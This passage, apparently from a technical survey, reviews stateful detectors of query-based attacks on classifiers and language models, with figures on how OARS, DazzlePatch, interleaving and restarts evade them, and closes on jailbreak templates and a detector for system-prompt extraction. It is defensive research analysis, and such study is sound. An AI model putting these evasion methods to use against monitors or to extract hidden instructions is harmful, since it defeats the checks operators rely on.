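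An encoder that ignores many changes to a picture may also ignore differences that matter to the classifier. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier detectors for flagging too many benign queries, but their main results don't include a false positive rate for AdvQDet. Ali and colleagues measured that rate on German traffic signs by counting how often a sign matched one of a different type.

| Sign | False positives at 0.90 | False positives at 0.95 |
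|---|---|---|
| Stop | 16% | 0.5% |
| Turn right ahead | 68% | 7% |
| Pedestrians | 40% | 13% |
| Speed limit 30 | 91% | 32% |
| Speed limit 20 | 100% | 33% |
| Bump | 77% | 40% |
| Speed limit 80 | 99.5% | 73% |

The right-hand column is the relevant one because Wang and colleagues use 0.95 for this collection. Some of the samples contain only 60 images, but every rate is above the 0.1% that Chen, Carlini and Wagner allowed, and five of the seven are more than a hundred times that. Two speed-limit signs differ only in a digit or two, and an encoder trained to be insensitive to cropping, recolouring and adversarial noise is apparently insensitive to the digits as well.

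Returning a stored answer makes these errors worse. If a picture of an 80 sign matches an earlier picture of a 30 sign, the service returns "30" to an honest user. This is harmless only when similar pictures usually have the same label, as they might in a collection of holiday photographs. An operator who needs to distinguish similar pictures would have to raise the threshold, which would make attacks easier, or reject matching queries openly.

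### Scoring groups of linked queries

Li, Zhang and colleagues designed Query Provenance Analysis (QPA) on the assumption that an attacker can keep any two queries fairly far apart. It adds up many similarities that are each too weak to trigger a detection.

QPA keeps a graph in which each query is a node. When a new query arrives, QPA links it to the most similar earlier one and weights the link by the share of hashes they have in common. It makes no link if the similarity is below a minimum, which it sets at the 90th percentile of similarities among about 1,000 benign images. By default QPA uses PIHA's hashes, so it differs from PIHA mainly in how it uses the similarities.

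An attack appears in this graph as a series of connected stars. While the attack estimates a gradient, its noisy copies all link to the current picture and form a star. The attack then takes a step, and the next batch forms a new star connected to the last. Unrelated pictures remain as single points or small scattered groups. In a sequence of benign queries that Li, Zhang and colleagues examined, 84% had no links.

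Each group's anomaly score is the sum of its link weights. An average would be easier to evade, because OARS makes each similarity smaller. Suppose an attack sends 200 queries, and each after the first shares only 20% of its hashes with its nearest predecessor. The average is 0.2, but the sum is 199 × 0.2, or about 40. Two nearly identical benign pictures might have a similarity of 0.9, which would give their group a score of only 0.9.

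To decide whether a score is unusually high, QPA applies Grubbs's test, a standard test for outliers. It compares the largest score with the mean and standard deviation, s, of all the scores:

G = (largest score − mean score) / s

If G exceeds a critical value, the system marks the group as suspicious, removes it and repeats the test. With 20 groups and QPA's 1% significance level, the critical value is about 2.9.

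Several large scores can keep this test from detecting any of them, because they also raise the mean and the standard deviation. With only 20 groups, three equally large attacks would bring G below the critical value. The sample must be larger in practice, since QPA found 94% of the queries when four attacks on different pictures ran together. With 1,000 groups, an attacker would need to run more than 50 equally large attacks at once.

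A high score doesn't prove an attack. Fifty video frames with similarities of 0.9 would score about 44, slightly more than the attack in the example. QPA therefore passes suspicious groups to a graph neural network, a classifier trained on recorded attacks and benign queries that takes the pattern of links as input. When Li, Zhang and colleagues removed this classifier in a test with HopSkipJump, the average false positive rate rose from 0% to 5.3%. Without the minimum similarity for a link, the rate rose to 1.3%, and detection on ImageNet failed completely.

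The classifier considers only groups of more than 15 queries, so QPA reacts more slowly than Blacklight. Against ordinary attacks, it took an average of 20 queries to detect an attack but went on to flag 96% of all attack queries, with a false positive rate of 0.04%. Blacklight flagged 71% and PIHA 77%. (These tests mixed one attack query with every 99 benign ones.)

OARS succeeded against QPA in 4.1% of attempts on average, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. All six attacks failed every time on ImageNet. Square Attack on CIFAR-10 had the highest success rate, at 20%, followed by QEBA at 18%. Li, Zhang and colleagues explain that these attacks sometimes finish within ten queries, before the group is large enough for the classifier. Simple disguises such as rotation and shifting succeeded 0.3% of the time.

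In one recorded attack, NES with OARS kept the similarity between queries below PIHA's detection threshold every time. The score for the group of linked queries still rose with each query, and the attack stopped after 614 queries because it could no longer find a direction that QPA accepted. This is consistent with the reasoning behind the design. But if an attacker kept the similarity between queries no higher than the minimum for linking them, there would be no group to score.

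### Angles between successive changes

Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, drop the distance between queries altogether and examine the direction in which each query differs from the one before. Their detector is called GWAD, short for "Gradient's Watch Adversarial Detection". From three successive queries it calculates two changes and the cosine of the angle between them, which they call the delta similarity:

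δᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁

delta similarity = cos(angle between δᵢ₋₁ and δᵢ)

Random noise makes this value very predictable. Suppose that an attack adds the noise patterns u₁, u₂ and u₃ to the same picture. The picture cancels out, which leaves the changes u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. In thousands of dimensions, independent noise patterns are almost exactly at right angles and have almost the same length, ℓ. The product of the two changes is then about −ℓ², and each change has a length of √2 × ℓ, so:

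delta similarity ≈ −ℓ² / (√2ℓ × √2ℓ) = −0.5

HopSkipJump produces a sharp peak at −0.5 and others at 1 and −1. NES adds noise in opposite pairs, such as u, −u, v and −v. The first two changes between queries are −2u and u + v, which have a dot product of −2ℓ² and lengths of 2ℓ and √2 × ℓ. The delta similarity is therefore −1/√2, or about −0.71, where Park and colleagues found the peak for NES.

Three unrelated photographs also give about −0.5 on average, by the same calculation. But photographs differ in contrast and often share broad features, so their values vary widely. The values from noisy copies are almost identical, so an attack shows up as narrow peaks in the distribution.

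GWAD collects the last 256 delta similarities in a histogram and passes it to a small neural network trained on histograms from benign queries and six attacks. On CIFAR-10 it recognised at least 99.5% of the histograms from those attacks, and every histogram from QEBA and SurFree, which were not in its training data. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 also worked on ImageNet, since delta similarities depend much more on the attack's procedure than on the images.

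Making the noise stronger changes its length but not the angles, so the main adjustment in OARS has no effect on GWAD. Park and colleagues ran NES with OARS at four noise settings. From the lowest setting to the highest, Blacklight's detection rate fell from 99.2% to 0%, while GWAD's stayed at 100%. The OARS versions of NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA never succeeded against GWAD, and the OARS version of Square Attack succeeded 5% of the time.

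GWAD's false alarm rate was also low on varied pictures, at 0% on CIFAR-10 and 0.03% on ImageNet. On aerial infrared images, which look very alike, it was 1.3%, compared with 16.9% for Blacklight. But on successive film frames it was 18%, not far below Blacklight's 25% and PIHA's 26%, possibly because successive frames differ mainly by random camera noise when nothing in the scene moves. The calculation above covers this case, so the frames would produce a peak at −0.5, as HopSkipJump does.

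GWAD depends on attack queries arriving one after another. An attacker who knows this can insert unrelated pictures between them. GWAD detected every attack with up to 1.5 unrelated pictures per attack query, but only about 80% with two and almost none with ten. Other customers' queries would have the same effect in a shared stream, so GWAD needs a separate history for each account or some way of sorting the queries first.

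Park and colleagues therefore added a filter and called the combination GWAD+. The filter shrinks each picture to 32 × 32 pixels, keeps only the outlines, and passes the query on if its outlines resemble those of one of the last 100 queries. GWAD+ detected over 99% of attacks even when the attacker sent 100 unrelated pictures after every ten attack queries.

The filter again compares queries with stored pictures, which GWAD was meant to avoid. An attacker could presumably get past this version by sending more than 100 unrelated pictures between each attack query and the next, but the attack would then need over 100 times as many queries.

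Park and colleagues measured detection at random moments during attacks of up to 100,000 queries, when the histogram would usually be full of attack queries. These measurements provide little evidence about how well the detector catches short attacks. In Wang and colleagues' tests without a defense, Square Attack needed an average of only 17 queries on CIFAR-10, so it could finish after contributing about 17 of the histogram's 256 values.

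### Trends in the model's scores

An operator can also look for signs of an attack in the classifier's answers. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, published in June 2026, proposes a detector that first gathers similar queries and then checks whether the classifier's scores for them show a trend over time. The second step is meant to remove false alarms from camera stills, different pictures with the same background, and noisy copies of a picture sent only to overwhelm the detector.

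The similarity step is a looser version of Blacklight. It sorts pixel values into bins 80 levels wide instead of 50, so larger changes can leave a value in the same bin. It also rounds a few values up at random, and it compares a random selection of windows (45 for a CIFAR-10 image and 75 for an ImageNet one) with those already seen in each group. The randomness is meant to stop attackers from working out the smallest change that avoids a match. The printed formula also adds a secret offset, but it lies between 0 and 1, so it can't move a whole-number pixel value into another bin. The protection must therefore come from the random rounding and the random choice of windows.

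Once a group contains 15 queries, the detector takes the label that the classifier gave to the first one and follows that label's score through the group. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, which measures whether values in a series are correlated with earlier ones:

Q = n(n + 2) × Σ rₖ² / (n − k)

Here n is the number of scores and rₖ is the correlation between scores k places apart. An attack uses earlier answers to choose each step, aiming to lower the score of the correct label or raise that of another, so its scores tend to drift. The detector flags the group if uncorrelated scores would have less than a 2.5% chance of producing a Q at least as high as the one observed. With 15 scores and only neighbouring ones compared, a correlation of about 0.53 is enough to flag the group.

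In the paper's tests, the 2.5% cut-off caught every sequence of 15 attack queries and wrongly flagged 2% of benign sequences, about the rate expected at that level. A stricter cut-off of 1% removed the false alarms but caught only 52% of the attacks. When the researchers hid the first 50 queries of each attack among thousands of other pictures, including camera stills, the complete detector identified attacks after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet.

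The researchers also tested the complete detector against a version of HopSkipJump that alters an image's frequency components to evade Blacklight, and report that it detected 100% of the attack queries. They tested OARS only against the similarity step. To evade that step on CIFAR-10, OARS needed noise of up to 13.7 levels for HopSkipJump, compared with 6.5 for Blacklight. The 13.7 levels are slightly more than a budget of 0.05 would allow in the final image. Without the random rounding, OARS settled on 14.9 levels. The researchers think that chance mismatches cause OARS to select noise too weak to evade detection reliably.

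None of the attacks using OARS succeeded against the similarity step, but each test used only 20 images, so the true success rate could be as high as about 17%. Only the ImageNet results show an improvement over Blacklight, because on CIFAR-10 the same attacks failed against both detectors.

The paper doesn't test an attacker who tries to hide the trend in the scores. Such an attacker might mix the attack queries with many noisy copies of the original picture, whose scores vary without drifting. This would take more queries but would weaken the trend that the test looks for. An operator can run the test even if customers receive only labels, because the classifier still calculates the scores internally.

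### The DazzlePatch evaluation

Ali and colleagues set out to check the claims for AdvQDet, GWAD and QPA. They describe all three original evaluations as reporting a 0% success rate for OARS, but only AdvQDet's reported this for every attack. In the evaluations of GWAD and QPA, Square Attack with OARS had some success. Ali and colleagues recommend measuring false positives, using the ℓ∞ norm, repeating attacks from new random starting points, trying several budgets, and designing an attack for the specific detector being tested. None of the three original evaluations did all of this.

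GWAD failed against the ordinary Square Attack. Ali and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, after filling GWAD's history so that the detector could react from the start. At a perturbation budget of 0.05, over 99% of the attacks succeeded, and GWAD flagged only 0.7% of their queries. Most of the resulting images exceeded the limit in Park and colleagues' own tests, which allowed a change of up to 10% of the image's ℓ2 norm. But at a budget of 0.01, 63.8% of attacks still succeeded, and nearly all of these met that limit.

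Short attacks are probably only part of the reason. At the smaller budget, where an attack should need more queries, GWAD still flagged only 8.7% of them. Square Attack changes patches instead of adding noise to the whole image, and GWAD was not trained on it or any other attack outside its set of six. Increasing the number of squares in each step, which helped the attack evade the other two detectors, made it easier for GWAD to detect.

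QPA also did worse than its designers' results suggest. On 200 ImageNet pictures, the standard Square Attack succeeded 32.5% of the time at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, even though QPA flagged 98% of its queries. Apparently, some pictures can be attacked successfully with the few queries that a group can contain before the classifier examines it. When the attack changed many squares at once, its success rate rose to 59.5% and QPA flagged only 17% of its queries.

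Ali and colleagues contrast this with a 1% success rate in the ℓ2 norm and conclude that the choice of norm makes a large difference. But their ℓ2 budgets were 0.5 and 1.0. If these are ordinary distances, they are far smaller than the ℓ2 change of up to 19.4 that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 allows on an ImageNet image. Much of the difference may therefore come from the size of the budget.

AdvQDet withstood Square Attack much better. The standard version of the attack succeeded 4.5% of the time, always on its first query, before the detector had stored anything to compare it with. Wang and colleagues had found a success rate of 0%, but they note that most attacks submit the unaltered picture first, which gives the detector something to compare later queries with. An attacker who already knows the correct label can skip that query.

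Ali and colleagues developed DazzlePatch, a form of query blinding, to get past AdvQDet. It replaces part of each query with material from unrelated images so that successive queries look less alike. It restores the original content at the end, so the final example stays within the perturbation budget even though the earlier queries exceed it.

The table shows the share of 200 ImageNet pictures for which an attack on AdvQDet had succeeded after a given number of runs. The Square Attack column is for the version that changes many squares at once. The last column is for a detector that adds random cropping as a defence.

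| Budget | Runs so far | Square Attack | DazzlePatch | DazzlePatch, with random cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 14% | 21% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 24.5% | 39% | 21.5% |
| 0.07 | 16 | 31% | 54% | 35% |
| 0.09 | 22 | 49% | 75.5% | 49% |

The highest figure combines many attempts with a budget almost twice the one that Wang and colleagues used. At the original budget, a single run succeeded for about one picture in five, compared with the reported 0%, and AdvQDet flagged only 41% of the queries. The encoder's response depended on the material added. When that material was random noise instead of parts of real pictures, AdvQDet flagged 99.6% of the queries and the success rate fell to 5%.

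The Square Attack results need a different explanation, because AdvQDet flagged 99.7% of those queries. Even in a run of the maximum 700 queries, only about two would have received a new answer. The successes must therefore come almost entirely from the first couple of queries in each run, so 22 runs amount to about 44 attempts with large random changes. Better features can't prevent these early successes if the store is empty at the start of each run.

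DazzlePatch also worked against QPA. It succeeded for 34.5% of pictures in one run at a budget of 0.05, and for 87.5% after 15 runs with budgets of up to 0.09. Square Attack with many squares reached a higher success rate, 96%, but QPA flagged 11% to 20% of its queries and at most 3.5% of DazzlePatch's. An operator who closes accounts after a match would therefore hinder Square Attack more than DazzlePatch.

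### Restarts and additional defences

These tests assume that the operator clears the store between runs. QPA does this every 24 hours, so 15 runs would take about two weeks. Ali and colleagues report that QPA's designers expected an attacker who pauses at each detection to need 333 days on average, but the time varies widely between attacks. On ImageNet, QPA first detected Square Attack after about 18 queries, and the attack needs an average of 346 queries without a defence. At 18 queries a day, the attack would take 19 days.

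Wang and colleagues don't say how often an operator of AdvQDet should clear the store. If the operator kept queries for a month, 22 runs would take almost two years, but the store would need about 300 gigabytes at ten million queries a day, and honest users' pictures would be more likely to match an old one by accident.

Random cropping makes the attack harder without any change to the store. The system crops each picture at random and enlarges what remains, which often removes some of the unrelated material that DazzlePatch adds. In the last row of the table, this lowered the success rate from 75.5% to 49% and raised the share of flagged queries from 53% to 68%. Ali and colleagues then adjusted the attack and allowed 5,000 queries instead of 700. At a budget of 0.05, the success rate of a single run rose from 11% to 17%, so the attacker gained relatively little from the extra queries. An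 operator would have to check how much random cropping reduces the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures.

All of Ali and colleagues' attacks used the model's scores. DazzlePatch updates its search only with answers to queries that the detector didn't flag, and an attacker who sees only labels would find it harder to tell these answers from stored ones. Ali and colleagues expect their method could also work with a label-only attack but leave this for later research.

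## Tracing altered text, software and queries used to copy a model

An image can change slightly in every pixel and still look the same, so a detector can search for small differences between pixel values. In text, however, changing one letter of "film" gives "firm", which means something else, while "movie" means the same as "film" but shares only two letters with it. An operator who wants to link altered copies of a text or program therefore first has to decide which changes count as small.

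### Measuring closeness in text

A simple measure of word overlap can compare the sentence "The film was dull and slow" with each of two altered versions. It divides the number of words that two sentences share by the number of distinct words across the two.

| Altered version | Shared words | Different words in both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The movie was boring and slow | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| The film was clever and quick | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

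One version keeps the meaning and the other reverses it, but their overlap with the original is the same.

An embedding represents a word or sentence as a list of numbers, which a model learns by giving similar lists to words that people use in similar ways. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose that one number measures how closely a word relates to cinema and the other how favourable it is:

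- film (1, 0) and movie (0.9, 0)
- dull (0, −1) and boring (0.2, −0.8)
- slow (0, −0.5) and quick (0, 0.5)
- clever (0, 1)

Leaving out "the", "was" and "and", and adding up the rest, gives (1, −1.5) for the original, (1.1, −1.3) for the version with synonyms and (1, 1.5) for the reversed one. Their cosine similarities to the original are:

synonyms: (1 × 1.1 + 1.5 × 1.3) / √(3.25 × 2.90) ≈ 0.99

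reversed: (1 × 1 − 1.5 × 1.5) / 3.25 ≈ −0.38

Real embeddings separate the two versions less clearly, because "dull" and "clever" appear in the same kinds of sentence and all three sentences are about a film. A threshold loose enough to link most paraphrases may therefore also link a sentence to its opposite.

### Blacklight on film reviews

TextFooler is an attack that makes a text classifier mislabel a passage by replacing words with synonyms. It first submits the passage with one word missing at a time to find which words most affect the classifier's output, then tries synonyms for those words. To detect such attacks, Li and colleagues adapted Blacklight by replacing each word with its embedding before rounding and hashing the values. They tested this version on IMDB film reviews.

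| Attack | Success rate without Blacklight | Average queries without Blacklight | Blacklight's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 86% | 537 | 99.7% |
| TextFooler | 100% | 669 | 99.7% |
| Hard Label | 100% | 4,642 | 99.9% |

Blacklight detected every attack at the second query, and no attack succeeded when it rejected the matching queries. It wrongly flagged 0.49% of benign texts, which would be 4,900 a day on a service that receives a million texts a day.

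These results don't show that the embeddings helped, because a detector that only compared words would probably have linked most of the queries too. TextFooler's early queries differ from the original review by only a missing word, and its later ones by the few words it has replaced so far.

Feng and colleagues confirmed the result on 100 texts, where Blacklight cut TextFooler's success rate from 100% to zero. They then applied OARS, their method of learning from rejections, to text. It adjusted the edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, instead of the distance between pixels. It succeeded 78% of the time and changed an average of 20% of the words.

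Feng and colleagues call this result preliminary. Changing 20% of a 200-word review means changing 40 words, which a reader might notice. But the result shows that Blacklight's success against the ordinary attack depended on the queries being almost identical.

### Programs that change but still work

Many malware classifiers represent a program as a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it calls a certain system function or contacts a certain network address. The natural distance between two programs is the number of features that differ. Attackers can increase this distance by adding features that the program never uses, without changing how the program works. An equally large change to a photograph would usually be visible.

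Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, therefore combine several signs of an attack. Their detector, also called MalProtect, calculates six scores for each new query:

- how close it is to the nearest stored query, relative to the average distance between programs in the training data
- how many features it has in common with a stored query, relative to the average for two training programs
- how many features it has, relative to the training programs and, as a separate score, to the stored queries
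- how badly an autoencoder reproduces it, again with separate scores relative to the training programs and the stored queries

The distance score is:

(average distance in training data − smallest distance to a stored query) / average distance in training data

If pairs of training programs differ by 200 features on average and the new query differs from a stored one by only ten, the score is 0.95. The score for shared features detects attackers who add features to increase that distance, because all altered copies of a program must keep the features that make it malicious.

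A logistic regression or a small neural network combines the six scores into one decision. If it detects an attack, MalProtect returns the label "malware". To an attacker who has submitted malware, this looks like an ordinary failed attempt, so the attacker learns less than from a rejection. But an honest developer whose program causes a false alarm also receives the label "malware".

Rashid and Such tested MalProtect on two collections of Android programs and one of Windows programs, using six classifiers. The table shows how often malware evaded both the detector and the classifier when the attacker had the classifier's training data.

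| Collection | No detector | Simple distance rule | PRADA | Stateful Detection | MalProtect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo (Android) | 84% | 57.5% | 46.9% | 37.5% | 13% |
| SLEIPNIR (Windows) | 94% | 43.8% | 19.3% | 50.3% | 5% |
| DREBIN (Android) | 91% | 71.3% | 62.0% | 69.9% | 6% |

The figures without a detector are peak values and the middle columns are averages, so they aren't strictly comparable. MalProtect needed about two to six queries to detect an attack. The comparison puts Stateful Detection at a disadvantage, because Rashid and Such left out its learned encoder, which they considered unsuitable for malware.

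MalProtect's success apparently has little to do with linking altered copies. When Rashid and Such measured how much each score influenced the decision, the autoencoder's error relative to the training programs mattered most, and the scores based on similarity between queries mattered less. The autoencoder score indicates whether a program looks unusual. It depends only on the new query and the training data, so it would be the same if no earlier queries were stored.

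Knowing how MalProtect worked did not help an attacker much, though Rashid and Such tried only one strategy, on the two Android collections. In all the tests, they altered lists of features instead of real programs. They undid any change they expected to break the program, and they cite earlier research in which just over 60% of programs altered under similar rules ran in a test environment.

IIoT-SDA, a detector for malware in industrial equipment, arranges a program's code in a matrix and encodes the matrix with a trained neural network. It then compares the result with the 11 nearest stored queries from the same account and rejects the new query if it is too similar to them. Feng and colleagues tested IIoT-SDA with the same six attacks they used on images.

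| Attack | Success rate, unmodified | Success rate with OARS | Average queries with OARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 10% | 97% | 3,924 |
| Square Attack | 57% | 100% | 615 |
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 100% | 985 |
| QEBA | 0% | 100% | 675 |
| SurFree | 91% | 98% | 455 |
| Boundary Attack | 0% | 30% | 398 |

SurFree hardly needed OARS. The unmodified attacks stopped at their first rejection, so the 91% of SurFree attacks that finished did so without a match, after an average of 210 queries.

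The perturbation budget was 0.2, four times the usual budget for images. Feng and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the classifier mislabelled a matrix altered within that budget, whether or not the matrix still represented a working program. The results show that IIoT-SDA often fails to link altered matrices. Arbitrary changes to a program's code usually break it, so the results don't show how easily someone could disguise working malware.

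### Queries that copy a model

An attacker may also try to copy a model by collecting its answers to many queries and training another model on them. Some copying attacks generate altered versions of a few starting pictures, which leaves traces much like those of an adversarial attack.

PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for these traces in the distribution of distances between queries. For each query from an account, it measures the distance to the nearest earlier one. Its designers assumed that these distances follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, when the user is honest. PRADA checks this with the Shapiro–Wilk test:

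W = (Σ aᵢ d₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (dᵢ − d̄)²

Here dᵢ are the distances, d₍ᵢ₎ are the same distances sorted by size, and d̄ is their mean. The constants aᵢ come from the spacing expected in a normal sample, so W is close to 1 if the distances are normally distributed. If an attacker makes many pictures by altering earlier ones by the same amount, the distances cluster at that value and W falls. PRADA flags the account when W is too low.

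PRADA needs many distances between queries before it can detect a pattern. Li and colleagues found that it took 111 to 115 queries to detect attacks that search for adversarial examples. It was also much less accurate when all users' queries were kept in one store, because each new query hardly changed the overall distribution. On malware, Rashid and Such found that it produced many false positives in nearly all of their collections.

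SEAT, proposed by Zhang and colleagues in 2021, looks for pairs of similar queries within an account. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), it compares queries using a similarity encoder strengthened by adversarial training.

Neither approach works well if the attacker doesn't derive queries from one another. Someone copying a language model can send sentences from Wikipedia or a long list of separate medical questions. These queries don't come from a common source input, so there may be no similar pairs or unusual cluster of distances to find.

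Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested the detectors PRADA and SEAT on 14 combinations of copying queries and ordinary text queries. Both did about as well as flagging query streams at random. PRADA flagged 49.0% of the attackers' streams and 51.6% of the honest ones, while SEAT flagged 15.0% and 14.3%, respectively.

Liu and colleagues also tested SEAT's method with a text encoder and a threshold based on ordinary traffic. It caught 64.3% of batches made up entirely of copying queries when it flagged deviations in only one direction. Flagging deviations in either direction caught all of them but also wrongly flagged 13% of honest batches. Copying queries are therefore more alike than ordinary ones in some attacks and more varied in others.

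Their own detector doesn't look for related queries at all. It compares the embeddings of a batch of 1,500 queries with those of past honest traffic, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k within the batch + average k within past traffic − 2 × average k between the two

The function k is high when two queries have similar embeddings. If the batch has the same mix of queries as past traffic, all three averages are about equal and the total is close to zero. If the mix is different, the average for pairs with one query from each set is lower and the total rises.

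This detector flagged every batch that consisted entirely of copying queries, 93.7% of batches with a tenth copying queries, and 59.0% of those with a twentieth, or 75 queries. It flagged only 0.3% of honest batches. Liu and colleagues had set the threshold so that 5% of comparisons between two honest batches would exceed it, but they averaged each new batch's score over 20 such comparisons, which probably explains why the rate was below 5%.

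The honest batches came from the same collections as the reference traffic, so the 0.3% doesn't cover a customer who starts sending a new kind of text, which would also change the mix. An alarm shows that the batch is unusual but doesn't identify which queries belong together.

### One pattern in many inputs

The queries in adversarial reprogramming share a perturbation, the frame that makes the classifier do a new task, instead of a source input. If δ is the frame and x and z are two of the pictures it surrounds, the difference between the queries is:

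(x + δ) − (z + δ) = x − z

Pixel distance is a poor way to detect a frame shared by two queries, because the frame's identical pixels cancel out when the queries are compared. In the attack that Zheng and colleagues studied, the frame covered 10,176 of 50,176 pixels. If the pictures inside differed as much as unrelated pictures do, the shared frame would reduce the ℓ2 distance between two queries by only about 11%.

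Zheng and colleagues tested Stateful Detection against attackers who developed the frame entirely by querying the target, and against others who first prepared it on a substitute model. The ranges in the table cover two target models and two attack settings.

| Pictures | Frame prepared on a substitute | Queries | Detections | Share of possible detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | No | 43,680–51,480 | 779–980 | 91–97% |
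| Skin lesions | Yes | 4,680–8,580 | 73–148 | 80–88% |
| Retinas | No | 110,400–134,400 | 1,794–2,266 | 83–86% |
| Retinas | Yes | 14,400–26,400 | 193–461 | 68–89% |

Preparation saved the attacker most of the accounts. The reprogrammed classifiers were about equally accurate either way, at 76% to 82%.

Some of these detections probably come from near-copies, since the attack estimates gradients from noisy versions of each framed picture. Without a prepared frame, the query counts correspond to 46 to 66 versions of each picture, so nearly all of a query's 50 nearest neighbours could be versions of the same picture. With a prepared frame, each picture had too few versions for this, so the detector must have linked different pictures.

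The detector's encoder groups pictures by class, so the detector may have been responding to the pictures' subject as much as to the frame. Zheng and colleagues set its threshold on varied ImageNet pictures, so a clinic that sent only skin photographs might set it off even without a frame. Zheng's team did not test the detector against an attacker who tries to evade it.

Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a language model's safety rules, pose a similar problem. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) divides a typical jailbreak into a reusable template and a payload, the harmful request itself. Two prompts with the same template can ask for entirely different things, so a measure that compares whole prompts may miss the shared template if the payloads are long.

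### Reworded prompts to a language model

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, a detector that links reworded prompts by their meaning. It is meant to stop users from extracting a language model's system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives it. An attacker may ask for these instructions many times in different words, and each request may look harmless on its own.

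AdvGuard turns each prompt into an embedding and finds the most similar earlier prompt in the same session. It links the two if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. To set this threshold, Nayan and colleagues took 10,000 ordinary prompts, measured how similar each was to its second-nearest neighbour, and chose the value that 80% of these similarities fell below. A fifth of the ordinary prompts therefore had at least two neighbours close enough to link, so a single link is very weak evidence of an attack.

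AdvGuard judges groups of linked prompts much as Query Provenance Analysis does, using summed similarities, Grubbs's test and a graph neural network. This analysis needs at least 30 prompts in a group. Until a group reaches that size, AdvGuard relies on a separate classifier that examines each prompt on its own.

Nayan and colleagues mixed prompts from four published attack methods with nine times as many ordinary prompts from five collections. AdvGuard caught between 91.1% and 100% of the attack prompts and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary ones. For two of the attack methods, it wrongly flagged 3.4% of mathematical word problems but less than 1% of prompts from the other four collections, possibly because word problems often follow similar patterns. In tests with real conversations, where successive questions tend to resemble each other, AdvGuard caught every attack prompt and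 wrongly flagged 1.3% to 3.4% of ordinary ones.

These error rates are for the whole system, including the classifier that examines prompts individually, so they don't measure how well embedding similarity alone would work. All the prompts were in English, and the tests covered single sessions. The attack prompts came from published sets and had the same aim but weren't necessarily rewordings of a single original, so the results are better evidence that AdvGuard can detect a shared purpose than that it can trace prompts to a common source.
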